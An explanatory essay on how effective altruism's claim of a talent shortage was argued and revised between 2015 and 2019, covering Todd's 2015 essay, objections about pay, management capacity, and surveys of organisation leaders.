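# How effective altruism revised its claim to be short of talent, 2015 to 2019

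## What it means to be short of money, people or capacity

Effective altruism is a research field and a social movement whose members try to find the ways of doing good that achieve the most, and then act on them. Scholars at Oxford University first formalized the idea. Tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply it, according to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website. They work on causes that seem to have little in common, including malaria nets, factory farming, the next pandemic and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence.

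Someone who wants to help can give money or working time, and it matters a good deal which is scarcer. In 2015 a careers organisation within the movement said the shortage was mostly of people. Capable people applied for jobs, and organisations turned many of them away. By late 2018 the same careers organisation was telling readers that its wording had caused confusion.

### Donors, workers and the main funder

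80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free advice to people who want their careers to do a lot of good. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in 2011, after a lecture on their early ideas led several people in the audience to change their career plans. Its name refers to the length of a working life, counted as 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Because the organisation gives careers advice, readers would naturally take its description of what the movement lacked as a suggestion about what to do with their own lives, which is a large part of why the wording mattered.

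Its best-known early idea was earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary, typically 20 to 50%. The standard example in 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* is Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google. An engineer on $250,000 who gives away half can pay the salaries of nearly two nonprofit chief executives at $65,000 each, and still has more to live on than either of them. In 2022 Kaufman left Google to help build a system that monitors wastewater for new pandemics.

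That second job is direct work, which means working on a problem oneself rather than funding others to do so. The entry *Direct work* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, counts jobs in government and companies as well as charities. It includes both frontline work and support roles that make colleagues more productive.

80,000 Hours leaned heavily towards earning to give in its first years and towards direct work from about 2015, according to the EA Forum. The early preference made sense because the movement had a group of interested people but hardly any money around 2012, as Todd recalled in 80,000 Hours' 2020 interview *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*. Salaries at 80,000 Hours began at about £15,000 a year.

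The choice between donating and working also depends on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do a job nearly as well if a given person did not take it. If a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the post and done many of the same operations, so the surgeon's career choice saved fewer than 100 lives. Donations seem harder to replace. Few people give away 30% of their income, so if one donor did not, someone else would be unlikely to give that money instead.

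Todd came to think that readers were taking the replaceability argument too far. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), he apologised for having perhaps put people off jobs at high-impact organisations. He argued that the employer may find nobody else at the salary offered, that the top candidate may be much better than the runner-up, and that the runner-up is free to do something useful elsewhere. The first two points assume an employer who struggles to hire, and they are much weaker when there are many good candidates.

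Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder in this history. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). For most of its existence, its people worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025).

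### Three organisations

A constraint here means the input whose increase would raise output most. *Why we look at the limiting factor instead of the problem scale*, an early 2019 post by Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, gives a medical example. The supply of surgeons limits the number of operations long before the supply of patients does. The huge number of people who need surgery makes it look like a promising cause, but it would make no practical difference if ten times as many needed it.

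Readers of the post disagreed about how strict such a cap is. One argued that effort spent on anything but the limiting factor is wasted. On this view, doubling a charity's funding without fixing its logistics helps nobody, and might put more pressure on the people who run the logistics. Another, who worked at a group concerned with wild animals, replied that money can raise a limit. Suppose X dollars help Y animals until some limit is reached, and raising the limit costs a further Z dollars for each additional Y animals. The cost per animal then rises from X/Y below the limit to (X + Z)/Y above it, so helping more animals becomes more expensive but remains possible.

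Both can be right over different periods. The charity's number of surgeons is fixed this month, but over ten years it can pay to train more. Much of the later argument about hiring can be read as a disagreement about how large Z is, and how long it takes to raise the limit, when that limit is the time of experienced staff.

Explanations of money and talent constraints in effective altruism usually compare two imaginary organisations. The example appears in the EA Forum's *Constraints on effective altruism* and, earlier, on the reference site Effective Altruism Concepts. Each organisation has ten staff and wants to grow. Organisation A has $5 million a year, enough to pay more people, but has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B has under $1 million a year, which only just covers its present costs. Several suitable people have offered to work there, but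 it cannot afford them. A is more talent-constrained, so a good application would help it more than it would help B, while B is more funding-constrained and would gain more from a donation.

We can add a third organisation, C, to the original pair. C has A's money and B's applicants but lacks management capacity, meaning the time and skill that senior staff have for hiring, training and supervising others. Its few experienced staff have no time to spare (80,000 Hours and its critics discussed in 2018 why such time is so scarce). C therefore can't grow, even though it has enough money and enough people who could do the job.

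Here is an illustration with invented numbers. In one year C has money for 10 hires, 40 suitable applicants, and management time for 3 new people. Each hire uses up one unit of all three, so the number of hires is the smallest of the three figures:

hires = min(10, 40, 3) = 3

| Change | Money for | Suitable applicants | Management time for | Hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 40 | 3 | 3 |
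| Donations double | 20 | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| Applicants double | 10 | 80 | 3 | 3 |
| Senior staff hand over other duties | 10 | 40 | 7 | 7 |
| Management time grows further | 10 | 40 | 15 | 10 |

A donor who gives C another million dollars adds nobody to its staff, and neither does a careers adviser who sends it another 40 candidates. Freeing four units of senior time adds four people. In the last row, C has become limited by money, as B is, so a donation now leads to a hire.

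C can also overcome its shortage gradually, by hiring in stages. Suppose new staff need close supervision only in their first year. If C takes three people a year, it needs four years to fill its ten posts. But if one of the first three is an experienced manager who can supervise four more new staff from the second year, C can hire seven people that year and fill every post in two years. This requires C to find such a manager, among the applicants or elsewhere.

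That catch makes the word "talent" ambiguous. C's director could truthfully say that C is short of talent, meaning experienced managers, but the 40 applicants would take that to mean C needed people like them.

Replaceability also differs between the organisations. If the only suitable candidate for a post at A does not apply, the post stays empty and A loses everything that person would have done. If one of the three candidates C would have hired does not apply, C hires the fourth-best of 40 and loses the difference between what the two would have done. That difference could still be large, but "they are desperate for people" is a much stronger reason to apply to A than to C.

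A formula that takes the smallest of three numbers oversimplifies real organisations. The EA Forum describes A and B as ends of a spectrum, and money can buy some of the other inputs, since higher pay may draw better applicants or tempt a manager away from another employer. In March 2014, Vipul Naik suggested that organisations which complain of a talent shortage may just not be paying enough, though the EA Forum notes considerations on the other side. People disagreed throughout the period about how far higher pay could solve the problem.

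A later term for C's position is "absorption constraint", meaning a limit on how many capable people organisations can select, train, manage and trust in a given time, even when money and applicants are available. Writers in 2018 and 2019 instead discussed its parts, such as management capacity, hiring slots, trust, and vetting (judging which applicants or projects deserve a job or a grant). The EA Forum's entry covered only the contrast between talent and money until June 2021, when an editor renamed it and widened it to include vetting, coordination and other limits, according to its edit history.

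### An organisation, a problem area, a movement

A, B and C are single employers, but people in effective altruism also called whole problem areas, and sometimes the entire movement, talent-constrained. The phrase does not always mean the same thing.

An organisation is short of talent when a lack of skilled staff is the main thing holding back its work. A problem area such as AI safety or global poverty is short of talent, roughly, when one more suitable worker would achieve much more than a donation the size of that worker's salary. This is close to the definition Todd gave in 2015. An area can be short of talent even where no employer has a vacancy, for instance because nobody has yet founded the organisation it needs. Calling the movement short of talent is a claim about what its members should do with their lives.

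Todd explained this last sense in a comment on Kat Woods's *“EA” doesn’t have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps* (2018). He wrote that when 80,000 Hours called the landscape more talent-constrained than funding-constrained, it typically meant that, given its view of which causes matter most, people aligned with effective altruism could generally do more good through direct work than through earning to give. This could be true even if every organisation in the movement had crowded hiring rounds. The claim also depends on 80,000 Hours' ranking of causes, so a reader who ranks them differently has no particular reason to accept it.

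Woods had written the post because people were arguing about "EA" as a single thing, and it estimated the gaps for each cause separately. In global poverty, Woods estimated a talent gap of about 10 people and a money gap of about $86 million, which would take 1,720 people to fill if each earned $100,000 and gave away half. AI safety was short of about 50people, but most of its projects were very well funded. Animal charities were short of over 100 people, and the size of their money gap depended on whether a donor agreed with the one grantmaker who controlled nearly half of the funding. Woods was not very confident in the individual figures, only in the claim that the gaps differed.

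One commenter thought that Woods had also confused the number of vacancies with the number of people the problem needs. The commenter argued that ten people might fill the vacancies at poverty charities close to effective altruism, but that ending global poverty takes more than ten people, and that someone who cared about it could train as a development economist instead of donating. The objection is fair, because Woods's poverty figure mostly counted roles that existing charities would fill from within the movement, plus a few charities that someone might found.

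Whether a problem area is mainly short of money or people can also change within a few years. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) named factory farming as the main exception to its thesis, because the field had plenty of keen volunteers and too little money to employ them. By September 2017 Lewis Bollard, who worked on farm animal welfare at Open Philanthropy, was saying that this had been true until about eighteen months earlier, but that talent was now the bigger gap, largely because Open Philanthropy had entered the field. Another of Woods's commenters suspected that a lack of money still explained the shortage of talent, since most animal charities paid poorly even by nonprofit standards.

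Much of the later confusion came from mixing up these levels. An area can be short of people with deep expertise in machine learning. A careers adviser can sum up that shortage and several others by saying that the movement is short of talent, and a capable generalist can then conclude that organisations are waiting for applications from people like them. The generalist may be wrong even if the area is short of machine learning experts.

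### Main documents, 2015 to 2019

The argument took place in the following essays, surveys and posts, in applicants' accounts, and in the comments on them. Exact dates are from the EA Forum, where several of the pieces were cross-posts.

- 27 November 2015: Benjamin Todd's essay *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*
- March 2017: 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017), from an August 2016 survey of 16 organisations
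- Late 2017: 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), from a survey at the EA Leaders Forum that August
- 20 May 2018: Woods's post on the gaps in different causes
- 9 October 2018: the third leaders survey, by 80,000 Hours (2018)
- 12 October 2018: a follow-up by 80,000 Hours on the value of hires and the pace of hiring
- 12 November 2018: *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, by 80,000 Hours
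- 28 February 2019: *Dealing with Network Constraints*, by the forum user Raemon
- 9 March 2019: *EA is vetting-constrained*, by the forum user toonalfrink
- April 2019: a note by 80,000 Hours at the head of the 2015 essay, pointing readers to its clarifications
- 8 May 2019: *A Framework for Thinking about the EA Labor Market*, by Jon Behar
- 12 November 2019: Aaron Gertler's report on that year's survey at the EA Leaders Forum

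## The 2015 essay that urged a focus on talent gaps

In a November 2015 essay published by 80,000 Hours, its co-founder Benjamin Todd argued that effective altruists were thinking too much about money. He wrote that many of them saw doing good mainly as moving money into funding gaps, and he called this one of the community's more serious mistakes. He argued that it led people to earn and raise money when they might have been acquiring expertise, and to pass over problems where money could not buy much progress.

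The habit came from the movement's beginnings among people asking how to spend money to do the most good. Its most successful organisation, GiveWell, existed to answer that question for donors, and several other groups, such as Giving What We Can and Charity Science, encouraged people to give. Many members had joined through one of these groups, and some of them said that the world's most pressing problems mainly needed funding. Todd replied that the community had found funding gaps because it had mostly looked for them.

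Todd asked readers to imagine that the movement's founders had started by asking which job would let a talented young person have the most impact. They might have chosen different causes. A philanthropist can't easily buy better relations between the United States and China, but a young person can join the foreign service and become good at the work. Civil servants often oversee budgets of tens of millions of dollars a year, so one who is slightly more able and better motivated could make a large difference. Todd thought that hardly anyone in the movement had looked into these areas, though he did not claim that they were better than the existing causes.

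Todd addressed the essay only to people who thought they could do substantially more good than by giving cash to the world's poorest people. Cash transfers can use enormous sums, so anyone who thought they were the best option should also think that funding was the main problem.

### A shortage of "talent X"

Todd defined a cause as constrained by a type of talent if adding a paid worker with that talent would create much more progress than adding funding equal to the worker's salary.

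This example applies the definition to an invented research field that produces 200 units of progress a year and employs 20 statisticians at $80,000 each.

| Addition to the field | Extra progress per year |
|---|---|
| One statistician on $80,000 | 8 units |
| One press officer on $80,000 | 1 unit |
| A donation of $80,000 | 1 unit |

The statistician adds eight times as much as the donation, so the field is short of statisticians but not of press officers, who add no more than their salaries would. A press officer who hears only that the field is "talent-constrained" would not know this. Todd also did not say how much more progress counts as "much more", so if the differences in the table were smaller, two people could agree on every number and still disagree about whether there was a gap.

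He also gave economists a version in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which output changes when an input grows by 1%. In this version, a cause is short of X when output is much more elastic with respect to X than with respect to the money needed to pay for X at market rates. In the invented field, one more statistician means 5% more statisticians and 4% more output, an elasticity of 0.8. Another $80,000 adds 5% to the field's $1.6 million pay bill for statisticians and 0.5% to output, an elasticity of 0.1. The ratio is still eight to one because one salary is the same share of the pay bill as one statistician is of the workforce.

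This doesn't settle what a particular statistician should do, because the definition compares a person's work with their salary, and someone earning to give might donate much more or much less than that. Suppose a statistician could donate $160,000 a year from a job in finance. That would fund 2 units of progress, fewer than the 8 units from working in the field. If the statistician could donate $800,000, the money would fund 10 units, more than the 8 from working, provided the last dollar did as much good as the first. A cause can therefore be badly short of people even if some of those people should earn to give instead.

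The definition also starts with a worker who has already been found, judged suitable, trained and given something useful to do. If supervising the new statistician takes up 5 units of a senior colleague's work, the net gain falls from 8 units to 3. If nobody has time to supervise them, the gain may be close to zero, even though the statistician is just as skilled.

Todd suggested asking a cause's leaders how they would trade additional funding against potential hires, to find out how short of people the cause was. 80,000 Hours later asked the heads of effective altruist organisations questions of this kind.

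### The evidence, cause by cause

Todd argued that most of the causes effective altruists already supported were shorter of people than of money, even after allowing for replaceability. In international development, he wrote, GiveWell would recommend any new charity that met its criteria, giving its founders access to tens of millions of dollars. GiveWell had recently published a list of charities it wanted to see. Governments and large foundations would also pay people who could competently expand a proven programme. Because cash transfers could still take so much money, Todd claimed only that certain shortages of people in this field were at least as pressing as the shortage of funds.

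So few organisations promoted migration for humanitarian reasons that donors had hardly anything to fund, and Open Philanthropy was looking for opportunities. Most groups building the effective altruism movement said they struggled more with hiring than with fundraising. Todd also classed AI safety as limited more by talent than by funding.

In several of these cases, the person needed is a founder or leader. Development needs people to start charities, migration needs someone to set up a credible organisation, and the people who could readily get money for movement-building were "talented leaders" with a good plan. Such people create jobs for others. The evidence for a shortage of founders is decent, but it is much weaker for a shortage of prospective employees.

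The essay's only monetary figures came from biomedical research. 80,000 Hours had asked four professors how much annual funding they would trade for an "especially good researcher". The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two were in the millions. The career review that this work fed into, 80,000 Hours' *Biomedical research*, lists three professors and one mid-career researcher among its interviewees, so the count of four professors may be slightly wrong. One of the three, the Cambridge geneticist John Todd, said in 80,000 Hours' *Interview with a Cambridge Professor of Medical Genetics on research careers* that he would prefer a good person in his lab to an extra £500,000 a year.

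The career review also gives a good reason to discount these prices. A top researcher attracts grants, so a lab head who gives up £500,000 for one may expect to get some of it back. But labs compete for a fixed amount of grant money, so whatever the researcher brings in, some other lab loses. The lab head has no reason to subtract that loss, so a field of such labs would look shorter of researchers than it is.

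A shortage of excellent researchers did not mean that biomedical research needed more entrants. Two months before the essay, 80,000 Hours' *Are too many people going into biomedical research* (2015) said that probably too many people were entering the field. It warned that this was a very hard path for most of them and could be a serious mistake. It reported that in Britain only 3.5% of people with a science PhD reach a permanent research post in academia, and it advised readers to stay out unless they had a high chance of reaching the top. The November essay mentions complications in the biomedical case but omits this warning.

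Todd's main exception was factory farming, for which he relied on Jon Bockman of Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities. But Bockman made an exception for people with the potential to lead and innovate. Todd added that the position could reverse for anyone who thought meat substitutes were the best approach, since companies and universities could develop them.

He also quoted Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, from a 2013 conference call about careers. Karnofsky said GiveWell felt "a little bit money heavy and knowledge poor", although that might be temporary. GiveWell struggled to find people who knew how to get certain things done, and spending more would not bring in proportionally more of them. He wanted effective altruists to go into many different fields and become really good at things the movement did not yet know how to do. Following that advice would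 have meant working outside effective altruist organisations for the next several years.

### Why Todd expected the gap to grow

Todd forecast that talent would become even scarcer relative to funding over the next two to five years, because he expected a large increase in money but no comparable increase in workers. He estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold in a couple of years, since many of them had very high earning potential but had only just started their careers.

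Open Philanthropy was the other source. It was then making grants of several tens of millions of dollars a year and might eventually give away as much as $8 billion. Todd roughly estimated that spending this over 40 years would mean giving about $600 million a year, made up of $400 million from a 5% return and $200 million from the capital. That is correct for the first year, but the return shrinks as the capital does. A level payment of about $466 million a year would use up the fund in 40 years, while $600 million a year would empty it in under 23. At either rate, the grants had to grow several times over.

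Direct work had no similar source of growth. Existing staff would gain experience and be able to use more money, but Todd doubted that this would amount to tenfold growth. To stop the gap widening, he wrote, the community would need to "disproportionately absorb new direct workers compared to funders". He thought this might start to happen as outsiders noticed how much money was available. But newcomers need time to get involved, funders need time to check their skills and learn to trust them, and organisations need time to build capacity.

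In the essay, Todd had already given organisations' slow intake of people, which applicants and critics complained about in 2018 and 2019, as one cause of the talent gap. He argued that because of it the gap would last, and that people should start preparing to fill it. Someone applying for jobs might reasonably conclude instead that more applicants would not help organisations take people in any faster.

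The essay listed "executive" types who could manage a team among the people organisations needed, as well as people with experience of scaling an organisation very rapidly. Both would help organisations absorb new staff. But its proposals for coordination were about matching people to work, and none would have given a busy director more time to train anyone. The essay proposed more sharing of experience on the EA Forum, more research into which causes lacked talent, better ways for people to meet, and more enthusiasm for unusual projects.

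In a footnote, Todd suggested a deeper reason why funding might continue to outpace the supply of people, though he labelled it especially uncertain. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one person pays another to act for them but cannot easily check the work, and the two want different things. A donor can monitor someone paid to hand out malaria nets by counting the nets, but research, advocacy and management in a new field are much harder to monitor. Todd's example was paying ordinary computer scientists to study the risks of AI when they did not care about those risks. The funder could hardly tell from day to day whether they were making progress, and the scientists might struggle to guess which questions the funder thought important.

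A donor would therefore start with people they trust who share their values. Once those people are all busy, the donor can either give up on work that is hard to monitor or pay far more to align other people's incentives with their own. Extra money then buys less and less, and the donor would be much more excited to find another skilled person they trust than the money for another salary.

If this argument is right, the talent gap was partly a shortage of trusted people. A stranger with excellent skills remains outside the small trusted group until somebody has had time to get to know them, and neither more training nor more applications would change that.

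Todd had other reasons to expect the imbalance to last. Organisations in the movement had been good at attracting rich donors from outside it, and effective altruism appealed to people in finance and technology who would go on to earn a lot. Money is also interchangeable, so a funding gap is fairly easy to close once somebody identifies it, whereas a trusted team takes years to build.

### Was the pay too low?

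Vipul Naik raised the most natural objection to these claims twenty months before the essay, in *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations* (2014). He asked why an organisation that would turn down a large sum to get a superstar does not offer the superstar that money. Conversations with Todd helped prompt the post.

Naik considered five explanations. The organisation might be short of cash, which would make "talent-constrained" the wrong description. The right people might not exist, in which case the organisation is wishing for something it can't have. It might want only people willing to work for little, which makes some sense for an altruistic employer, since a demand for high pay can suggest the wrong motives. Large differences in pay might upset other staff. Or donors might dislike high salaries and stop giving to a charity that paid its chief executive $300,000.

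In a companion post, *Biomedical research, superstars, and innovation*, Naik asked the same question about John Todd's £500,000 figure. That was about $830,000 a year at the time, far more than a lab would normally pay a new researcher. Commenters found the gap less puzzling. One said that employers pay the lowest wage that will get them the worker, however much the worker is worth to them. Another doubted the valuation itself, because an established researcher has an incentive to make people like him seem rare.

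In the replies to the original post, Gwern, a well-known writer on the site, suggested that the real shortage was of people whose talent an employer could reliably recognise. A high salary attracts plenty of candidates but does not help the employer pick the good ones, and one bad hire can do a lot of damage. Another commenter feared that very high pay would make the pool worse by attracting people who were good at pretending.

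The forum user lukeprog, then chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit working on AI risk, wrote that he had joined with no executive experience and no relevant technical background. Nate Soares, a researcher there, had joined with no publications and had learned the relevant logic a few months before. Lukeprog thought both had been good hires. He wrote that there were probably others like them, but "I just don't know what they look like". He also admitted that he had repeatedly resisted higher salaries, and in retrospect he thought his board had been right to be less timid in two cases.

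The user owencb explained why even a coldly rational employer might value someone at far more than it pays them. When one person gets a high salary, similarly qualified colleagues learn what the employer is willing to pay and ask for more. For example, if a charity with ten staff on $60,000 each hired a star candidate for $150,000, the other ten might each negotiate a $15,000 raise (the figures are invented). The new hire would then cost the charity $300,000 a year, twice their salary. The charity could therefore truthfully say that it would give up $250,000 in donations for this person, and still refuse to pay them $150,000.

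Todd did not name Naik in the 2015 essay, but he addressed Naik's point. He wrote that money can always be converted into talent at some rate. In a talent-constrained cause the rate is poor, because employers may have to pay unusually high salaries or wait a long time for new people to train. Labour and capital are imperfect substitutes, and there are many kinds of labour.

Todd's account concedes more than it may seem to, because it allows that low pay can cause a talent gap, provided that raising pay enough would be expensive. The strength of Naik's objection therefore depends on the job. It is strong for roles such as operations or software, where plenty of people outside the movement have the skills and a better offer might tempt them, but weak where only a few dozen people in the world can do the work. Higher pay would not help in either case if the employer could not tell which applicants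 were good. The argument over salaries resumed in 2018 and 2019.

### Todd's doubts and his advice

Todd raised several objections himself. Anyone can help fill a funding gap, because all money is the same, but only people with the right skills can fill a given talent gap, so it is easier to build a community around donating. The effect of donations is also much easier to test than the effect of adding a talented person, because a charity can spend a certain sum, run a randomised trial and be fairly confident that more money will bring more of the same result. And someone who wants to devote 30% of their resources to doing good can give away 30% of their income, but usually can't do 30% of a job.

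He accepted that these points had weight. He thought they showed that the community had been right to focus on funding gaps at first, and that it should now move on.

Todd advised less earning to give and more direct work, including research, advocacy and entrepreneurship. A recent post on the EA Forum had argued that in the long run 50 to 80% of people should earn to give. Its main example was the Against Malaria Foundation, which needs only a couple of staff and can use millions of dollars. Todd answered that GiveWell had picked that charity precisely because money was its main bottleneck. He argued that the same reasoning, applied to GiveWell itself or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, would send most people into direct work. This is a good reply, but Todd's examples are as hand-picked as the malaria charity. The right proportion depends on the whole set of opportunities, which neither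 post had counted.

He still thought earning to give was promising for people in any of these positions, and strongest where several applied:

- they badly wanted a career with little direct impact, such as architecture, but still wanted to do good
- they were a really good fit for a very high-earning path, such as quantitative trading or founding a technology company
- they were extremely unsure which cause to support and wanted to save money until they knew
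- business was the best way for them to build skills and connections for later
- they would give only part of their resources, and less than it takes to become an expert
- they were prominent advocates of earning to give, for instance because the press had written about them
- they were already some way down the path and it was going well

Todd's suggestions for everyone else ranged widely. He wanted people to learn about American politics, China, the US military and the funding of science. He suggested a PhD (economics was a solid choice), a think tank, the civil service, or a start-up serving poor countries. He also listed jobs at effective altruist organisations, and said an effective altruist mindset was crucial for all of these options. Readers who concluded that the movement's own organisations were waiting for their applications had taken in only part of the essay. The mistake is understandable,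 because those organisations were the employers they knew best and they had just read that such places struggled to hire.

### What happened to the money

Todd checked his forecast nearly six years later in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021). He warned that the figures were extremely rough and mostly off the top of his head.

He had been right about Open Philanthropy. Its grants rose from around $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017. They then stopped rising for several years because Open Philanthropy wanted to evaluate its progress and build up its staff first. It still had billions to give away, but it faced a limit similar to the one its grantees faced.

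The tenfold rise in earning to give is harder to check, because the update does not count those donations separately, but none of the related figures rose nearly as much. GiveWell's donors other than Open Philanthropy gave about $40 million in 2015 and $80 million in 2019, and several other groups of donors had more than doubled their giving in five years. Todd put total donations at perhaps $160 million in 2015 and $420 million in early 2020, or 2.6 times as much. He thought this roughly matched the growth in the number of people.

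Todd estimated that the money donors had committed but not yet spent grew from about $10 billion in 2015 to about $46 billion by July 2021. Most of the increase came from rising asset prices and from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded in 2019 whose owners intended to give away most of their wealth. Todd illustrated the effect with what he called semi-made-up numbers, assuming that donors would employ 30% of the movement's members at $100,000 each and could spend 2% of their capital every year forever. The last row below subtracts FTX's $16.5 billion from his $46.1 billion total and keeps his other assumptions.

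| | Committed funds | Members | Cost of employing 30% | Yearly income at 2% | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $10bn | 2,500 | $75m | $200m | $125m |
| 2021 | $50bn | 7,500 | $225m | $1,000m | $775m |
| 2021 without FTX | $29.6bn | 7,500 | $225m | $592m | $367m |

Todd's forecast had come true by 2021, but largely for reasons he had not given. It had looked less certain from 2017 to 2019, when no new donor on the scale of Good Ventures appeared and he thought the number of people might be catching up with the funding. In those years, applicants began to say publicly that they could not find jobs.

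By 2021 he had also become much more specific about who was missing. The money had created a need for people who could think of large projects, people who could run them and hire others, and people who could judge them. He wrote that he would typically want more than $3 million a year in donations, and often more than $10 million, to give up one good person for such a role. In the comments on the forum copy of *Is effective altruism growing?*, he said he was especially excited about finding people who could run projects costing over $100 million a year.

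Supporting roles were valuable too, but their number depended on how many leaders there were to create them. 80,000 Hours estimated from a quick count of its job board that about 240 such roles came up each year, for perhaps 1,000 people early in their careers who wanted one.

Todd had called the success of FTX "arguably a huge vindication" of earning to give, while noting that the company could easily lose 80% of its value in a crash. In November 2022 it went bankrupt and lost essentially all of its value. On the table's figures, yearly income without FTX is about 2.6 times the cost of employing people, compared with 4.4 times with FTX and 2.7 times in 2015. The surplus in dollars would still be nearly three times as large as in 2015. This assumes that every other donor's wealth stayed at its 2021 level, which is unlikely, since Todd described the whole total as extremely volatile.

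80,000 Hours published a set of changes to its advice in May 2023 in response to the collapse. The mood on the EA Forum had also shifted. One later post that links to the 2021 update, from June 2023, is called *We can all help solve funding constraints. What stops us?* Another, from December 2024, claims in its title that it is nearly impossible for the movement's medium and large organisations to diversify their funding in the short to medium term. Totals for 2022 to 2026 on the same basis as Todd's are hard to find, so the balance between money and people in those years is much less certain than in 2021. Money was at least scarce enough again to draw complaints, and the six years in which it had grown faster than the supply of people had depended heavily on one company.

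## What the surveys of organisation leaders measured

In August 2016, nine months after Todd's essay, 80,000 Hours asked 16 effective altruist organisations whether they were shorter of people or money, and how large a donation would make up for not making their last hire. It put similar questions to senior staff in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 it ran the survey with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that organises the movement's conferences. According to 80,000 Hours' report on the third survey, *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), people had by then widely discussed the results and largely accepted them.

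From 2017, most respondents were guests at the EA Leaders Forum, a yearly meeting of a few dozen core members that the Centre for Effective Altruism has run since 2016. The organisers renamed it the Coordination Forum in 2020 and the Meta Coordination Forum in 2022. Surveys took place every year, but only some of the results were published, according to the EA Forum's *Meta Coordination Forum*.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Rating scale | Average rating |
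|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | 16 organisations | – | One scale, from 1 (talent) to 5 (funding) | 2.1 |
| August 2017 | 38 people | 86% | 0 to 4 for each | Talent 2.6, funding 1.1 |
| June 2018 | 37 people | 67% | 0 to 4 for each | Talent 2.8, funding 1.5 |
| July 2019 | 33 people | 59% | 1 to 5 for each | Close to 2018 after conversion |

The 2017 averages are those that 80,000 Hours gave a year later. Its original report had 2.5 for talent and 1.2 for funding.

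### How short of people, and how short of money

The 2016 scale ran from mainly short of talent to mainly short of funding, so an organisation with plenty of both had to give the same answer as one with too little of both. The average answer, 2.1, was nearer the talent end, and giving larger organisations more weight moved it to 1.6. Yet management teams spent an average of 12% of their time on fundraising and 9% on hiring, which is odd if talent was scarcer than funding. 80,000 Hours suggested that organisations might think the right candidates did not exist, might be putting too little effort into hiring, or might be spending their time on keeping existing staff.

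In 2017 the survey introduced separate scales for talent and funding, so leaders no longer had to choose between the two. The answers showed that many organisations felt no severe shortage of either. 80,000 Hours suggested in 2018 that these organisations were already the right size, or that something else, such as "management capacity", was holding them back.

The 2019 scale started at 1 instead of 0, so the organisers added 1 to every 2018 score before comparing the two years. This made the 2018 averages 3.8 for talent and 2.5 for funding, and views had changed very little since then. The 2019 form also defined the ends of the scale. An organisation was supposed to answer 1 for talent if many outstanding people wanted to work there and only a lack of money, a lack of capacity to absorb them, or its own choice kept it from hiring them. Organisation C, with 40 suitable applicants but management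 time for only three, should therefore have answered 1. Either few real organisations were like C, or their leaders did not apply the definition very strictly.

Scores like these are hard to interpret in concrete terms, so 80,000 Hours also asked in 2017 how much more good an organisation would do if its funding doubled for three years, and how much more if its pool of applicants doubled, adjusted for quality. The median answers from 18 people were 28% for funding and 40% for applicants.

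The difference between 28% and 40% is fairly small. In the elasticity terms of Todd's essay, a doubling that adds 28% corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.36, and one that adds 40% to about 0.49. His definition required a "much" larger figure, which 0.49 hardly is. The match is loose, because a bigger applicant pool is not the same as an extra worker, and 80,000 Hours thought people might have understood the doubling quite differently. The question also left out cost. An organisation with a $5 million budget needs another $5 million to double its funding, while doubling its applicants might be much cheaper.

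80,000 Hours also warned in the 2017 report that money could become the problem. It had asked 22 donors who were earning to give and supporting movement-building organisations how much they expected to donate. Including later updates and Open Philanthropy's new support for these organisations, the total was $11.1 million a year, rising to $38.7 million in five years. That is growth of 28% a year, but many of the organisations had been growing their budgets by over 50% a year. A budget growing at 50% a year becomes 7.6 times as large in five years, while the expected donations would become only 3.5 times as large. Existing donations only just covered the large organisations, so new projects could not count on finding money either.

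### What it would take to give up a recent hire

The numbers that attracted the most attention came from a question about losing staff. In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked leaders how much money today would make them indifferent to a typical recent hire "having to stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years". The words "or anyone" meant that leaders couldn't assume the person would do good work somewhere else. Typical senior hires were directors of operations or research, chief executives and founders. Junior hires included research assistants, events organisers and web developers.

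| Type of hire | Answers | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, 2017 | 24 | $500,000 | $1m | $19m | $8.2m |
| Senior, 2018 | 27 | $380,000 | $3m | $20m | $7.4m |
| Junior, 2017 | 23 | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1m | $1.3m |
| Junior, 2018 | 26 | $60,000 | $450,000 | $3.21m | $1.05m |

All the figures in the table come from the 2018 report. In the 2017 report, 80,000 Hours gave slightly lower means for 2017, $7.6 million for a senior hire and $1.2 million for a junior one.

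The means are much higher than the medians because a few people gave enormous answers. Answers had no upper limit but could not fall far below zero. In 2017, leaving out one outlier cut the mean for senior hires from $7.6 million to $3.6 million. With 24 answers, this implies that the outlier was about $100 million. 80,000 Hours checked that it was not an error. For junior hires that year, the mean was higher than the 90th percentile, so about nine in ten respondents gave an answer below the mean.

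Between 2017 and 2018, the mean reported value of a senior hire fell by a tenth while the median tripled, so the direction of the trend depends on which statistic is used. 80,000 Hours called the two years' answers very similar, which is reasonable given how few people answered and how widely they disagreed.

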